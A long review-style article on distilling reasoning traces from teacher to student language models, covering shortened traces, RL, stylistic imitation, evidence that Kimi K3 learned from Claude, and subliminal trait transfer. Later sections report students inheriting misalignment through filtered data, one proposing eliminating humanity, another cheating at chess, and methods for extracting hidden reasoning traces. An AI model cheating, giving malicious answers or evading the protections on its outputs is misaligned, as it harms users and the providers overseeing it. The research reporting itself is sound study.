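*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) has the most detailed comparison. It tests whether shorter traces reduce the compute needed for distillation. The researchers used two open-weight teachers whose traces are not hidden, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, and kept about 280,000 correct traces from each. Two other models then rewrote every trace and were told to keep the essential steps, the key insights and the final answer. For the Qwen teacher, Llama-3.3-70B cut the traces to 14% of their length on average, and Ministral-14B cut them to 9%.

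The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of three students with the Qwen teacher. In these runs the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For the fourth row, they cut off each full trace at the length of Ministral's version.

| Text used for training | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace and answer | 52.8 | 65.7 | 86.2 |
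| Trace shortened by Llama-3.3-70B, and answer | 50.6 | 62.0 | 83.0 |
| Trace shortened by Ministral-14B, and answer | 50.0 | 62.1 | 81.5 |
| Beginning of the trace, and answer | 47.9 | 41.7 | 82.6 |
| Answer only | 39.0 | 59.0 | 78.1 |

Full traces gave the highest overall accuracy in every combination of teacher, student and training method the researchers tried. Students trained on shortened traces reached 89% to 96% of that accuracy. Anthropic's student with summaries reached 89% by the same measure, so the two experiments agree more closely than they appear to from their headlines.

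A figure like 96% understates the loss, because most of the questions are multiple choice, so a student can get some right by guessing, and it already knew other answers before training. Counting mistakes shows the loss more clearly. With shortened traces, the largest student in the table got 17.0% of the questions wrong instead of 13.8%, nearly a quarter more. Griot and colleagues don't give scores for the students before training, so their results show which kinds of text worked better, but not how much any of them improved the students.

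The averages also hide large differences between subjects. These are the scores of the same Qwen3.5-9B students on four of them.

| Text used for training | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace and answer | 94.3 | 94.5 | 75.5 | 84.8 |
| Trace shortened by Llama-3.3-70B, and answer | 90.4 | 92.8 | 71.5 | 81.7 |
| Beginning of the trace, and answer | 61.2 | 93.8 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
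| Answer only | 31.9 | 91.1 | 65.3 | 79.8 |

Leaving out the trace lowered the student's score by 62 points in mathematics and 3 in science. Many of the science questions test factual recall. A mathematics problem usually needs several steps, and the beginning of a trace often leaves out the important ones. A shortened version of the whole trace worked much better for mathematics than the beginning of the original, though both were a small fraction of the full length.

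Much of the 62-point loss probably comes from the student answering without working through the question, rather than from a lack of knowledge. A student trained on bare answers learns to answer at once, and the Llama student trained this way wrote an average of two tokens per question. The experiment therefore combines two effects, because the student sees no reasoning during training and does none during the test. When the researchers trained all of the students' weights instead of using LoRA, training on answers alone failed altogether. Two of the three students kept writing until they reached the 8,192-token limit on nearly every question. The researchers suggest that this kind of training needs a different setup, so those scores are a poor guide to how much a student can learn from answers alone.

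The same problem affects the shortened traces, though less severely. On a typical question, the Qwen3.5-9B student trained on full traces wrote about 4,200 characters of reasoning, and the one trained on Llama-3.3-70B's shortened versions wrote about 1,000. Part of the 3-point difference between them may come from the second student's shorter reasoning during the test. Long reasoning can also lower scores. The Llama student trained on full traces hit the token limit on 15% of questions and scored 45.8% in mathematics, compared with 58.1% after training on shortened traces.

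All the students went through their data once, so those with full traces trained on far more text. The Qwen students trained on about 635 million tokens of full traces, compared with 102 million for Llama-3.3-70B's shortened versions. The same training budget would cover about six times as many shortened traces, but the study doesn't test whether that would make up the difference.

The shortened traces also probably reveal more than the summaries that providers sell. The models that wrote them were told to keep every essential step, and another model rated 98% of them faithful to the original. A provider that doesn't want competitors to learn from its summaries has no reason to keep so much. The questions were also fairly easy. The Qwen teacher needed fewer than 2,000 characters of reasoning for the simplest arithmetic and nearly 19,000 for graduate-level science, but nearly 60% of its traces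 came from a single set of medical exam questions. The gap could be wider on problems that take a frontier model tens of thousands of tokens.

### What remains after reinforcement learning

Griot and colleagues tested their students straight after fine-tuning. A company that wants the best possible model would then train it with reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that tests which stop before that stage overstate how much a competitor loses by not having the full traces. They make the same criticism of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026.

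In the researchers' own experiments, 3-billion-parameter Llama students learned mathematics either from full traces or from traces that another model had reconstructed from summaries. The student trained on full traces did better after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the two were about equal on the harder benchmarks, and both did better than a student trained only with reinforcement learning. The researchers got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

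The gap between OpenAI's students persisted through reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict this. Several differences between the experiments could explain it. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was light, so its weaker students had less chance to catch up. Javaheri and colleagues also turned the summaries back into long traces before training on them, which gives the student an example of extended reasoning even when the details are invented. The subjects, mathematics and security, differ too. A student can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times while a program checks each answer instantly, but an attempt at a security task can take many steps and is harder to score. Reinforcement learning may close the gap only where attempts are quick and easy to score. The question remains open for large models, because Javaheri and colleagues lacked the computing power to apply reinforcement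 learning to distilled students with more than 3 billion parameters.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the researcher Nathan Lambert says he thinks traces matter less to a finished model than they used to. He describes fine-tuning on a teacher's output as the start of a long process, in which developers go on to generate and filter more data and then run extensive reinforcement learning. As the reinforcement learning stage has grown, he says, the teacher's share of the final performance has shrunk. This is an informed opinion rather than an experimental result, but it fits what Javaheri and colleagues found in small models.

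### New ability or ability the student already had

A student that improves after training on traces may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may have become reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. *s1* looks like the second case. A thousand worked solutions can't contain much mathematics that a 32-billion-parameter model hadn't met in pretraining, and training on 59,000 gave hardly better results. The student seems to have learned mainly to work at length and check its results, as in Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment with damaged traces.

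One way to separate the two cases is to give a model many attempts at each question. If it has a probability $p$ of solving a question on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With $k = 1$ this is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a student solves one problem on 2% of its attempts and another on 0.01%. In a hundred attempts, it has an 87% chance of solving the first at least once, but only a 1% chance of solving the second. If training raises its success rate on the first problem to 60%, the student has become more reliable at something it could already do. Raising its success rate on the second to 2% barely changes its accuracy, but gives it an 87% chance of solving that problem at least once in a hundred attempts.

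Javaheri and colleagues measured accuracy and pass@k on three sets of mathematics problems, after distillation and after reinforcement learning on the same questions. Reinforcement learning raised ordinary accuracy more than distillation did in almost every model, but distillation improved pass@k more when $k$ was large. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy, and in some cases the highest pass@k as well. In their small models, then, training on traces increased the number of problems the student could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

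This is partly because reinforcement learning needs at least one successful attempt to learn from, and a teacher's trace supplies one. The reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* compares sixteen attempts at each question. For the problem with a 2% success rate, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 28%, so training will soon find a success to reinforce. For the problem with a 0.01% success rate, the chance is 0.16%. When all sixteen attempts fail, each has the same score as the average, and the student learns nothing from them.

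The fine-tuning loss is largest where the student finds the teacher's text unlikely, so the student spreads its probability over all the approaches in the traces, including some it can't yet carry out. Javaheri and colleagues call this "mode-covering". It makes rare solutions more likely but can also cause more mistakes. Reinforcement learning tends to be "mode-seeking", meaning that it concentrates on approaches that already work, and it can make rare ones even rarer.

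A rise in pass@k does not prove that a model has gained a new ability. Over a hundred attempts, it can reach the right number by guessing or by faulty reasoning, and a test that checks only the answer will count it as correct. There is also no sharp line between having an ability and lacking it, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, including a correct proof it would never write in practice. It is more useful to ask how far training has moved a solution from practically impossible towards routine.

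Researchers also disagree about whether distillation or reinforcement learning works better. Javaheri and colleagues list three earlier papers that favour distillation and two that favour reinforcement learning. Their own result favours reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% when distilled and 47.0% with reinforcement learning alone. The gap between teacher and student may partly explain the difference. DeepSeek's teacher had 671 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the student, while the largest teacher that Javaheri and colleagues used in this comparison had 14 billion. A teacher that is only slightly more capable than the student produces few solutions that the student couldn't find by practising.

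How much a student gains from traces also depends on what it already knows. In *s1*, a thousand traces were enough to give a 32-billion-parameter model most of its gain, but 7-billion-parameter students kept improving on AIME 2025 as OpenThoughts increased its training set from a thousand examples towards a million. If traces only brought out existing ability, the smaller students should have stopped improving much sooner. A student that is strong in a subject probably needs only a few examples of how to reason about it, while a weaker one also has to learn the subject from the traces.

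### Gains outside the training domain

Griot and colleagues also tested their students on material left out of the training data, including six tests of everyday reasoning and reading, and questions on the humanities and social sciences. On the reasoning tests, the Qwen3.5-9B student scored 92.2% after training on full traces, 86.9% with traces shortened by Llama-3.3-70B and 76.5% with answers only. On the knowledge questions, the scores were 85.4%, 82.6% and 79.9%. So the advantage of full traces extends beyond the subjects in the training data. But the missing scores for untrained students are a bigger problem here, because without them we can't tell whether training on full traces improved the student's general reasoning or training on answers damaged it. The tests also consist of short questions much like the ones used for training, so they provide little evidence about transfer to a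 different kind of work.

Results from mathematics are less encouraging. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than twenty reasoning models and found that most that had improved at mathematics didn't transfer the gains to other areas. They also trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on worked solutions. The model trained with reinforcement learning improved in other areas too, while fine-tuning often made the model forget some of its general abilities. Javaheri and colleagues saw forgetting within mathematics as well, on a set of school word problems called GSM8K, and it was sometimes worse in students trained on reconstructed traces than in students trained on full ones.

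Traces from one subject do not improve a student at everything, so a company may need to collect them more than once. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a model moves into a new domain, citing CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A competitor could collect physics questions, have a frontier model answer them, and use the results as a first training set. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged": a laboratory with no training process of its own for a capability can gain a great deal from a small amount of data, while the same effort brings little in other areas.

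OpenAI's case for hiding traces depends partly on how far such gains spread. Its student models trained on coding and defensive security, but according to O'Shei, the company worries that hackers could use what a student learns. Finding a flaw to fix it takes many of the same steps as finding one to exploit it, so some transfer is likely, though a better score on defensive work doesn't measure how much.

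## How style and phrasing come across

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's replies copied its style better than its ability. The models wrote fluent, confident answers that human raters often liked about as much as ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training replies didn't cover well.

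Students trained on long reasoning traces do become more capable, by 40 points on AIME 2024 in one of the experiments above. They still copy style, but it is harder to separate from ability than a chatbot's confident tone, which doesn't make its answers more correct. In a reasoning trace, "wait" is both a verbal habit and the start of a check, so a student that writes it may have learned to check its work or only to write the word.

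### Favourite words

In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on DeepSeek-R1's traces for 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They kept every trace, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers. They counted three kinds of words in solutions to AIME 2024: conversational or hesitant words such as "hmm" and "maybe", connectives such as "but" and "alternatively", and mathematical words such as "define" and "simplify".

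Before training, the model used few connectives and very few hesitant words, and mostly worked step by step like a textbook. Afterwards, its word frequencies closely resembled DeepSeek-R1's, and its average solution grew from 1,148 tokens to 13,975. DAPO-32B, which other researchers trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems, still hardly ever wrote "maybe" or "alternatively". So the distilled model got these words from its teacher, since reinforcement learning alone didn't produce them in a model of this size, although DeepSeek's much larger model had picked up "wait" that way.

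The researchers tested whether the words matter by preventing the student from writing the most distinctive ones, including "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively" and "but". The table shows the student's accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Student | Student with the words banned |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 61.2 | 50.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 52.9 | 38.0 |
| HMMT 2025 (school mathematics competition) | 34.6 | 26.4 |
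| GPQA Diamond (science) | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| MATH500 (easier mathematics) | 93.8 | 91.7 |

With the ban in place, the student kept about three quarters of its gain on AIME 2024, so it had learned more than vocabulary. It also found ways around the ban. In one solution, it switched to Chinese and wrote the equivalent of "but wait a moment". The researchers used GPT-4o to count changes of approach and found 4.4 per AIME 2024 solution with the ban, compared with 7.9 without it.

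The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Banning words as common as "but" and "me" makes any text awkward, which may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to checking. Hu, Lu and colleagues also give the unrestricted student's AIME 2025 score as 50.0 in their main results, which would make the drop on that test 12 points instead of 15.

### Losing the habit of backtracking

Distillation can also remove habits. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. They asked a teacher model, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, to explain 40,000 reactions, then trained the student to write each explanation as its reasoning before giving the product. They measured backtracking by counting phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider".

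| Text | Traces with any backtracking | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3's explanations | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on them | 12.6% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B after two further stages of training on its own output | 14.6% | 0.33 |

The student's output also shrank, from an average of 3,934 tokens to about 500. Its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0%.

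These figures don't mean that Kimi K3 rarely backtracks when it solves a problem. The researchers had asked it for 150 to 300 words under five fixed headings, beginning with the type of reaction and ending with how a chemist would plan it in reverse. They had also shown it the correct product, so it didn't have to find the answer. They point out that either the format or the given answer could explain the lack of backtracking, and they didn't test the two separately. The student also trained on the explanations in Kimi K3's replies, not on its internal reasoning. It picked up the style of one set of documents, which a developer could change by rewriting the prompt. The count is also crude because it includes phrases like "rather than", and nobody has checked it against human judgement.

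Aneesh and colleagues suspect that the student lost the ability to revise its work along with the habit. When they asked it to consider alternatives, its backtracking phrases rose from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens, but its accuracy didn't improve. When they told it that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were, it abandoned 31% of its correct answers and fixed only 6% of its wrong ones. A neutral request to review its work made it abandon 6% of its correct answers.

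After the two further stages of training, telling the student it was wrong lowered its accuracy by 9.2 points compared with a neutral review, up from 3.7. Most of the increase came from the student having more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. The share of correct answers it abandoned barely rose, from 31% to 32%, although the researchers describe the larger drop in accuracy as growing fragility.

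It is also unclear whether the fragility came from the teacher's style. The untrained student got too few answers right for a useful comparison, and the chat software deleted its earlier reasoning before the second question, so it had only its answer to reconsider.

The same explanations worked very well for a stronger student, Qwen3.8-27B. Before training, it finished its reasoning within 16,384 tokens in only 41% of attempts. Afterwards it answered within a few hundred tokens, and its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 79.0%. A short, direct style was part of what this student needed, though the researchers didn't test how it responds when told it is wrong.

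### Knowing when to think longer

A student may copy the length of its teacher's traces without learning which questions need long ones. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, using human reaction times to measure difficulty. They gave arithmetic, logic and common-sense questions to DeepSeek-R1, its six distilled students and the ordinary instruction-following versions of the same six models. For each model, they correlated the logarithm of the number of tokens it used on a question with the logarithm of the time people took to answer it.

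| Models | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2 |
| Distilled students | 0.34 | 90.0 |
| Instruction-following versions | 0.53 | 85.7 |

The students were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts but worse at matching effort to difficulty. They wrote about as much as DeepSeek-R1 overall, but their longer traces came on different questions. Their trace lengths had a correlation of 0.32 with DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 0.39 for their ordinary counterparts, though that difference could be chance.

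Hu, Peng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning doesn't teach a student to stop early on an easy question, whereas reinforcement learning favours long reasoning only where it raises the score. This is plausible, and model size can't explain the students' drop, because their counterparts are the same size. A proper test would need small models that had learned long reasoning through reinforcement learning.

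They also propose a "Linear Inflation Law", under which a student lengthens every answer by a factor of about 2.44, however hard the question is. The evidence is weak. They divided each model's average token count by its accuracy and compared the results for students and counterparts, but an average over a whole model can't show what happens on individual questions.

The student that Hu, Lu and colleagues trained doesn't follow the law either. It wrote 7 times as many tokens as its base model on the fairly easy MATH500 and 17 times as many on the hard HMMT. A student can apparently learn that a competition problem needs more work than a textbook exercise and still be poor at judging small differences between easy questions.

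### Tracing single sentences

All these measurements compare averages over many texts. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed a way to examine each sentence a student writes. The student first answers questions that weren't in its training data, and a program splits the reasoning into sentences. Three models then read the same text: the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. Each model gives a probability $p_k$ to every token, and the method combines these into one value for a sentence of $n$ tokens:

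$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k\right)$$

This is the geometric mean, so a long sentence doesn't get a low value just because it is long. If all three values are close, the sentence counts as shared. Otherwise the method compares the teacher's value with that of the student before distillation. If one is clearly higher, the sentence gets that model's label. If the two are close to each other but not to the distilled student's value, the sentence counts as boosted. The table shows invented examples in which a difference of more than 0.1 counts as clear.

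| Sentence | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So 2x = 8." | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.84 | Shared |
| "Wait, let me check that." | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Teacher |
| "Hence the result follows." | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Student |
| "Let me restate the problem." | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.60 | Boosted |

Liu and colleagues applied this to two of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and to LIMO-v2, a model that other researchers fine-tuned on 800 examples. On average, more than 70% of sentences at any given point in a solution were teacher or boosted sentences. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the model goes over the question and plans its approach. So students carry their teacher's way of working over to new questions, including the order of its steps.

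In DeepSeek's two models, teacher sentences were more common in correct solutions, and boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones. Distillation evidently also strengthens some of the student's own habits, which aren't always useful. But the link with correctness is only a correlation, and a student may write more like its teacher on easier problems.

The researchers also used the labels to choose training data. They had several DeepSeek-R1 solutions to each question and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the one with the most teacher sentences. The trained model averaged 58.7% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.2% when it was trained on solutions picked at random. But training on the longest solutions gave 57.9%, so most of the gain may come from length.

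The "teacher" label can't show which model a student learned from, because any model that reasons at length would probably give "Wait, let me check that" a high probability. Identifying the teacher requires tests designed for that purpose. The method also needs the teacher's token probabilities, so an outsider can't normally use it on a closed model.

### Kimi K3 and the wording of Claude

Nobody outside Moonshot knows what Kimi K3 was trained on. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that Kimi K3's training data included Claude's reasoning. They had recovered text that closely matches the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 in length, though they can't confirm that every word is right. They used short pieces of this text for prefilling, which means writing the first words of a model's reasoning and letting the model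 continue.

The researchers chose 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. For each question, they started Kimi K3's reasoning with the first 1% of Opus's, often fewer than ten tokens. Kimi K3 then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole visible answer.

On one geometry question, the borrowed text was only "This is a known". Opus's answer has the heading "Setting Up Coordinates" and begins by placing the points on a number line. After those four words, Kimi K3 produced the same heading and nearly the same first sentence. Without them, it used no heading and began "Let the points lie on a coordinate line". This is an extreme case, and the researchers show the closest match from many attempts.

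For every question, the researchers scored how many sequences of one to three words an answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer. They took the best score from batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100 answers and averaged those four scores. For comparison, they repeated this with Inkling, another open-weight model, and then had Kimi K3 and Inkling supply each other's opening words. In the last two rows of the table, the score measures overlap with the answer of the model that supplied the opening words.

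| Model answering | Source of the opening words | Science and mathematics: without → with | Other subjects: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.160 → 0.305 | 0.203 → 0.289 |
| Inkling | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.205 → 0.217 | 0.239 → 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337 → 0.359 | 0.263 → 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | 0.411 → 0.414 | 0.306 → 0.320 |

Kimi K3's answers moved towards Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions. Only the two changes in the first row remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

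GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, wasn't part of that test, but it was one of six models that Panfilov and colleagues gave the first four words of Opus's reasoning on 90 mathematics and programming problems. They trained a classifier to tell each model's traces from Opus's, where a score of 1 means it can always tell them apart and 0.5 means it is guessing. The opening words lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.94 for GLM-5.2 and from 0.99 to 0.97 for Kimi K3, so both models' reasoning could still easily be distinguished from Opus's.

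The researchers also listed the 40 most characteristic phrases of each model. Without the opening words, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 had any in common with Opus. With the opening words, Kimi K3 shared 12 and GLM-5.2 shared 15. Most of the shared phrases were variations on a few mannerisms, such as "let me think about", so the counts overstate the number of separate habits.

A further test gave each model Opus's complete reasoning on a question and measured how likely it was to write the next 16 tokens of Opus's answer exactly. Kimi K3 would need about $10^5$ attempts to do so, GLM-5.2 about $10^7$, and Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash more than $10^{14}$. The gaps are smaller per token. A model that needs $N$ attempts has an average probability of roughly $N^{-1/16}$ per token, or 0.49 for Kimi K3, 0.37 for GLM-5.2 and less than 0.14 for the other two. None of the models had memorised the reasoning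 itself, as even Kimi K3 would need around $10^{10}$ attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of it.

### Other explanations for the resemblance

Panfilov and colleagues say that their analysis can't establish distillation. The models may just be imitating their context, since any language model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given. Inkling is the best evidence against this, because it started about as far from Opus as Kimi K3 did and hardly moved. The effect of prefix length is also evidence against it. One word of Opus's reasoning was enough to shift GLM-5.2's style, and the effect levelled off after about eight words. A model picking up the style from the prompt should have kept changing as it received more. The words seem to cue a style that the model already had.

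The test with swapped openings is less reassuring than it looks, because Kimi K3 had less room to move towards Inkling. Even without borrowed words, its science and mathematics answers overlapped more with Inkling's (0.337) than its prefilled answers did with Opus's (0.305).

Another control, however, indicates that much of the shift in Kimi K3's reasoning is not specific to Opus. When the researchers used opening words from Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, the classifier's score for Kimi K3 against Opus fell to 0.96, slightly lower than with Opus's own words. Kimi K3 also picked up about nine of Opus's characteristic phrases, compared with 12 before, and GLM-5.2 picked up about six, compared with 15. Kimi K3's normal reasoning in the first test was clipped, with lines like "We need derive coordinates", and any opening in full sentences may have switched it to a fuller style. Kimi K2.5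 could itself have learned from Claude, though, which would make its words a poor control.

Shared web data is harder to rule out. People often post Claude's answers online, and some of the full reasoning that Anthropic's service used to return may be there too. A model trained on enough of this text could learn to associate Claude's way of starting with Claude's way of answering, even if its developer never queried Claude. The comparison with Inkling would rule this out only if Inkling had trained on much the same web text, which nobody has shown.

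Even if Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's output, the evidence points more to visible answers than to hidden reasoning. Kimi K3's answers moved much closer to Opus's wording, while the reasoning stayed easy to tell apart. This test neither confirms nor contradicts the extraction campaigns attributed to Moonshot.

The most useful addition would be a student model whose training data is known. None of the six models is known to have trained on Opus's reasoning, so there is no way to tell whether a rise from 0.160 to 0.305 matches what distillation would produce. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of an open model on Opus's answers, another on its reasoning and a third on ordinary web text that mentions Claude, then give all three the same four words.

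## Whether hidden preferences and safety training come across

A student model picks up its teacher's phrasing because the phrasing is in the training text. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up one of the teacher's preferences even when the text contains no reference to it. They called this subliminal learning.

Researchers instructed GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love a particular animal or tree, such as the owl, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on those sequences. The student named its teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports the same result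 when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces instead of numbers.

Misalignment, here a tendency to give harmful or malicious answers, also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained a teacher to behave this way and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave some harmful answers. One misaligned student proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) note in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that the original study found the same with reasoning traces, so removing every objectionable sentence from a set of traces may not make the set safe.

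The effect does not seem to come from numbers that the filter missed. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* quotes Cloud as saying that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at matching them to traits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the effect, although an overlooked 666 would still be there after shuffling.

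### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how unrelated text can carry a trait. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and one small training step towards a trait changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta_T$. On any unrelated input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by

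$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T,$$

where $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is then

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. The teacher's step went in the direction that reduces the loss on the trait most steeply, so any small step partly in that direction also reduces that loss.

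Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its output on some input is $3a - b$. Training on the trait raises the teacher's $a$ by 0.1 and its $b$ by 0.2, so its output rises by 0.1. The student matches this by raising $a$ by 0.03 and lowering $b$ by 0.01. Its $b$ moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the overlap between the two weight changes is still positive, at $0.1 \times 0.03 - 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.001$.

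The argument fails when the student and teacher start from different weights. Their outputs then differ for many reasons unrelated to owls, and the student's $J$ differs from the teacher's. The square becomes a product of two unrelated matrices, which can push the student toward a preference for owls or away from it.

The theorem covers only a single training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens over a whole training run. The teacher was a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three spare outputs with no meaning. The student started from the same weights, saw only random noise, and learned to match only the spare outputs. Afterwards it recognised 55.3% of digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its updates overlapped very slightly with those that would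 have taught it digits directly (average cosine similarity 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction). When the researchers removed the overlapping part of each update, the student matched the spare outputs just as well but recognised only 10.1% of digits.

Hidden traits don't always transfer. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained non-quantum image networks to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students with the same starting weights to copy only those networks' answers about digits. Students that were convolutional networks, a common type, picked up almost none of the confusion.

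In language models, whether a trait transfers also depends on the training method. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activations in a particular direction, and that fine-tuning shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. The student picked up the trait when they used LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. If that holds for larger models, many serious distillation runs are at less risk than the owl experiment suggests. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 result also depends on LoRA.

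### Copies of one model and students from other families

Copies of the same model can pass on skills and behaviours as well as preferences such as a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and fine-tuned a student on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on number sequences, answered in French for 23.5% of questions with a woman's name and none with a man's. A third student, whose teacher cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without the training. The students in the French and chess experiments learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, which a competitor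 normally can't see.

Askin and colleagues showed that a teacher's misalignment passes to the student even in on-policy distillation, and more strongly than with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's replies. Filtering the text can't help much, because the student writes all of it. Distilling from an aligned teacher restored the student's alignment.

All of these students began as copies of the same model as their teacher, but a competitor's student normally starts from a different model. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls failed to pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues suggest that this happens because different models represent the same concept by different directions. They found that shifting an OLMo model in its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with that trait. A competitor could also use the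 teacher as a judge to score the student's attempts. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a judge's hidden preference can reach the student through its scores alone, but they didn't detect this when the judge and student were different models.

In one exception, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) modified the method to use replies to ordinary instructions, and favourable attitudes to a person, country or religion then passed between model families despite heavy filtering. This is probably because any language model can pick up the faint associations in ordinary prose, whereas those in a list of numbers affect only a copy of the model that wrote it.

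Any student model can imitate a fault that is visible in its training text, even without a hidden channel. Reasoning traces can make this better or worse. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on bad answers that Qwen3-32B had given on request. When a later prompt repeated the wording of that request, the student gave misaligned answers about 6.3% of the time if the training data left out Qwen's reasoning, and 3.1% if it included it. The researchers suggest that the traces contain a reason for the bad answers, such as that the user wants a wrong one, so the student learns less from those answers about how to behave in general.

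### The claim that safeguards are lost

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic says, without citing a test, that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum, which also cites no test, says that models distilled for coding have learned "little, if any, of the safety training" of their teachers.

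The claim is plausible. If hidden traits rarely pass between different models, a student is unlikely to pick up a tendency to refuse from text about something else. It also can't inherit safeguards outside the teacher's weights, such as a provider's screening of requests and closing of accounts. But a student may have had its own safety training before distillation, and its developer can add more afterwards. Its safety depends on what the training data contained, how fine-tuning affected its earlier training, and what the developer did next.

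### Refusals missing from the data

A competitor that wants a better coding model sends the teacher model coding questions, which rarely call for a refusal. The competitor would probably also discard any refusals, because they don't solve the coding problem. This is an inference from what competitors want, since nobody has published the data that competitors collected.

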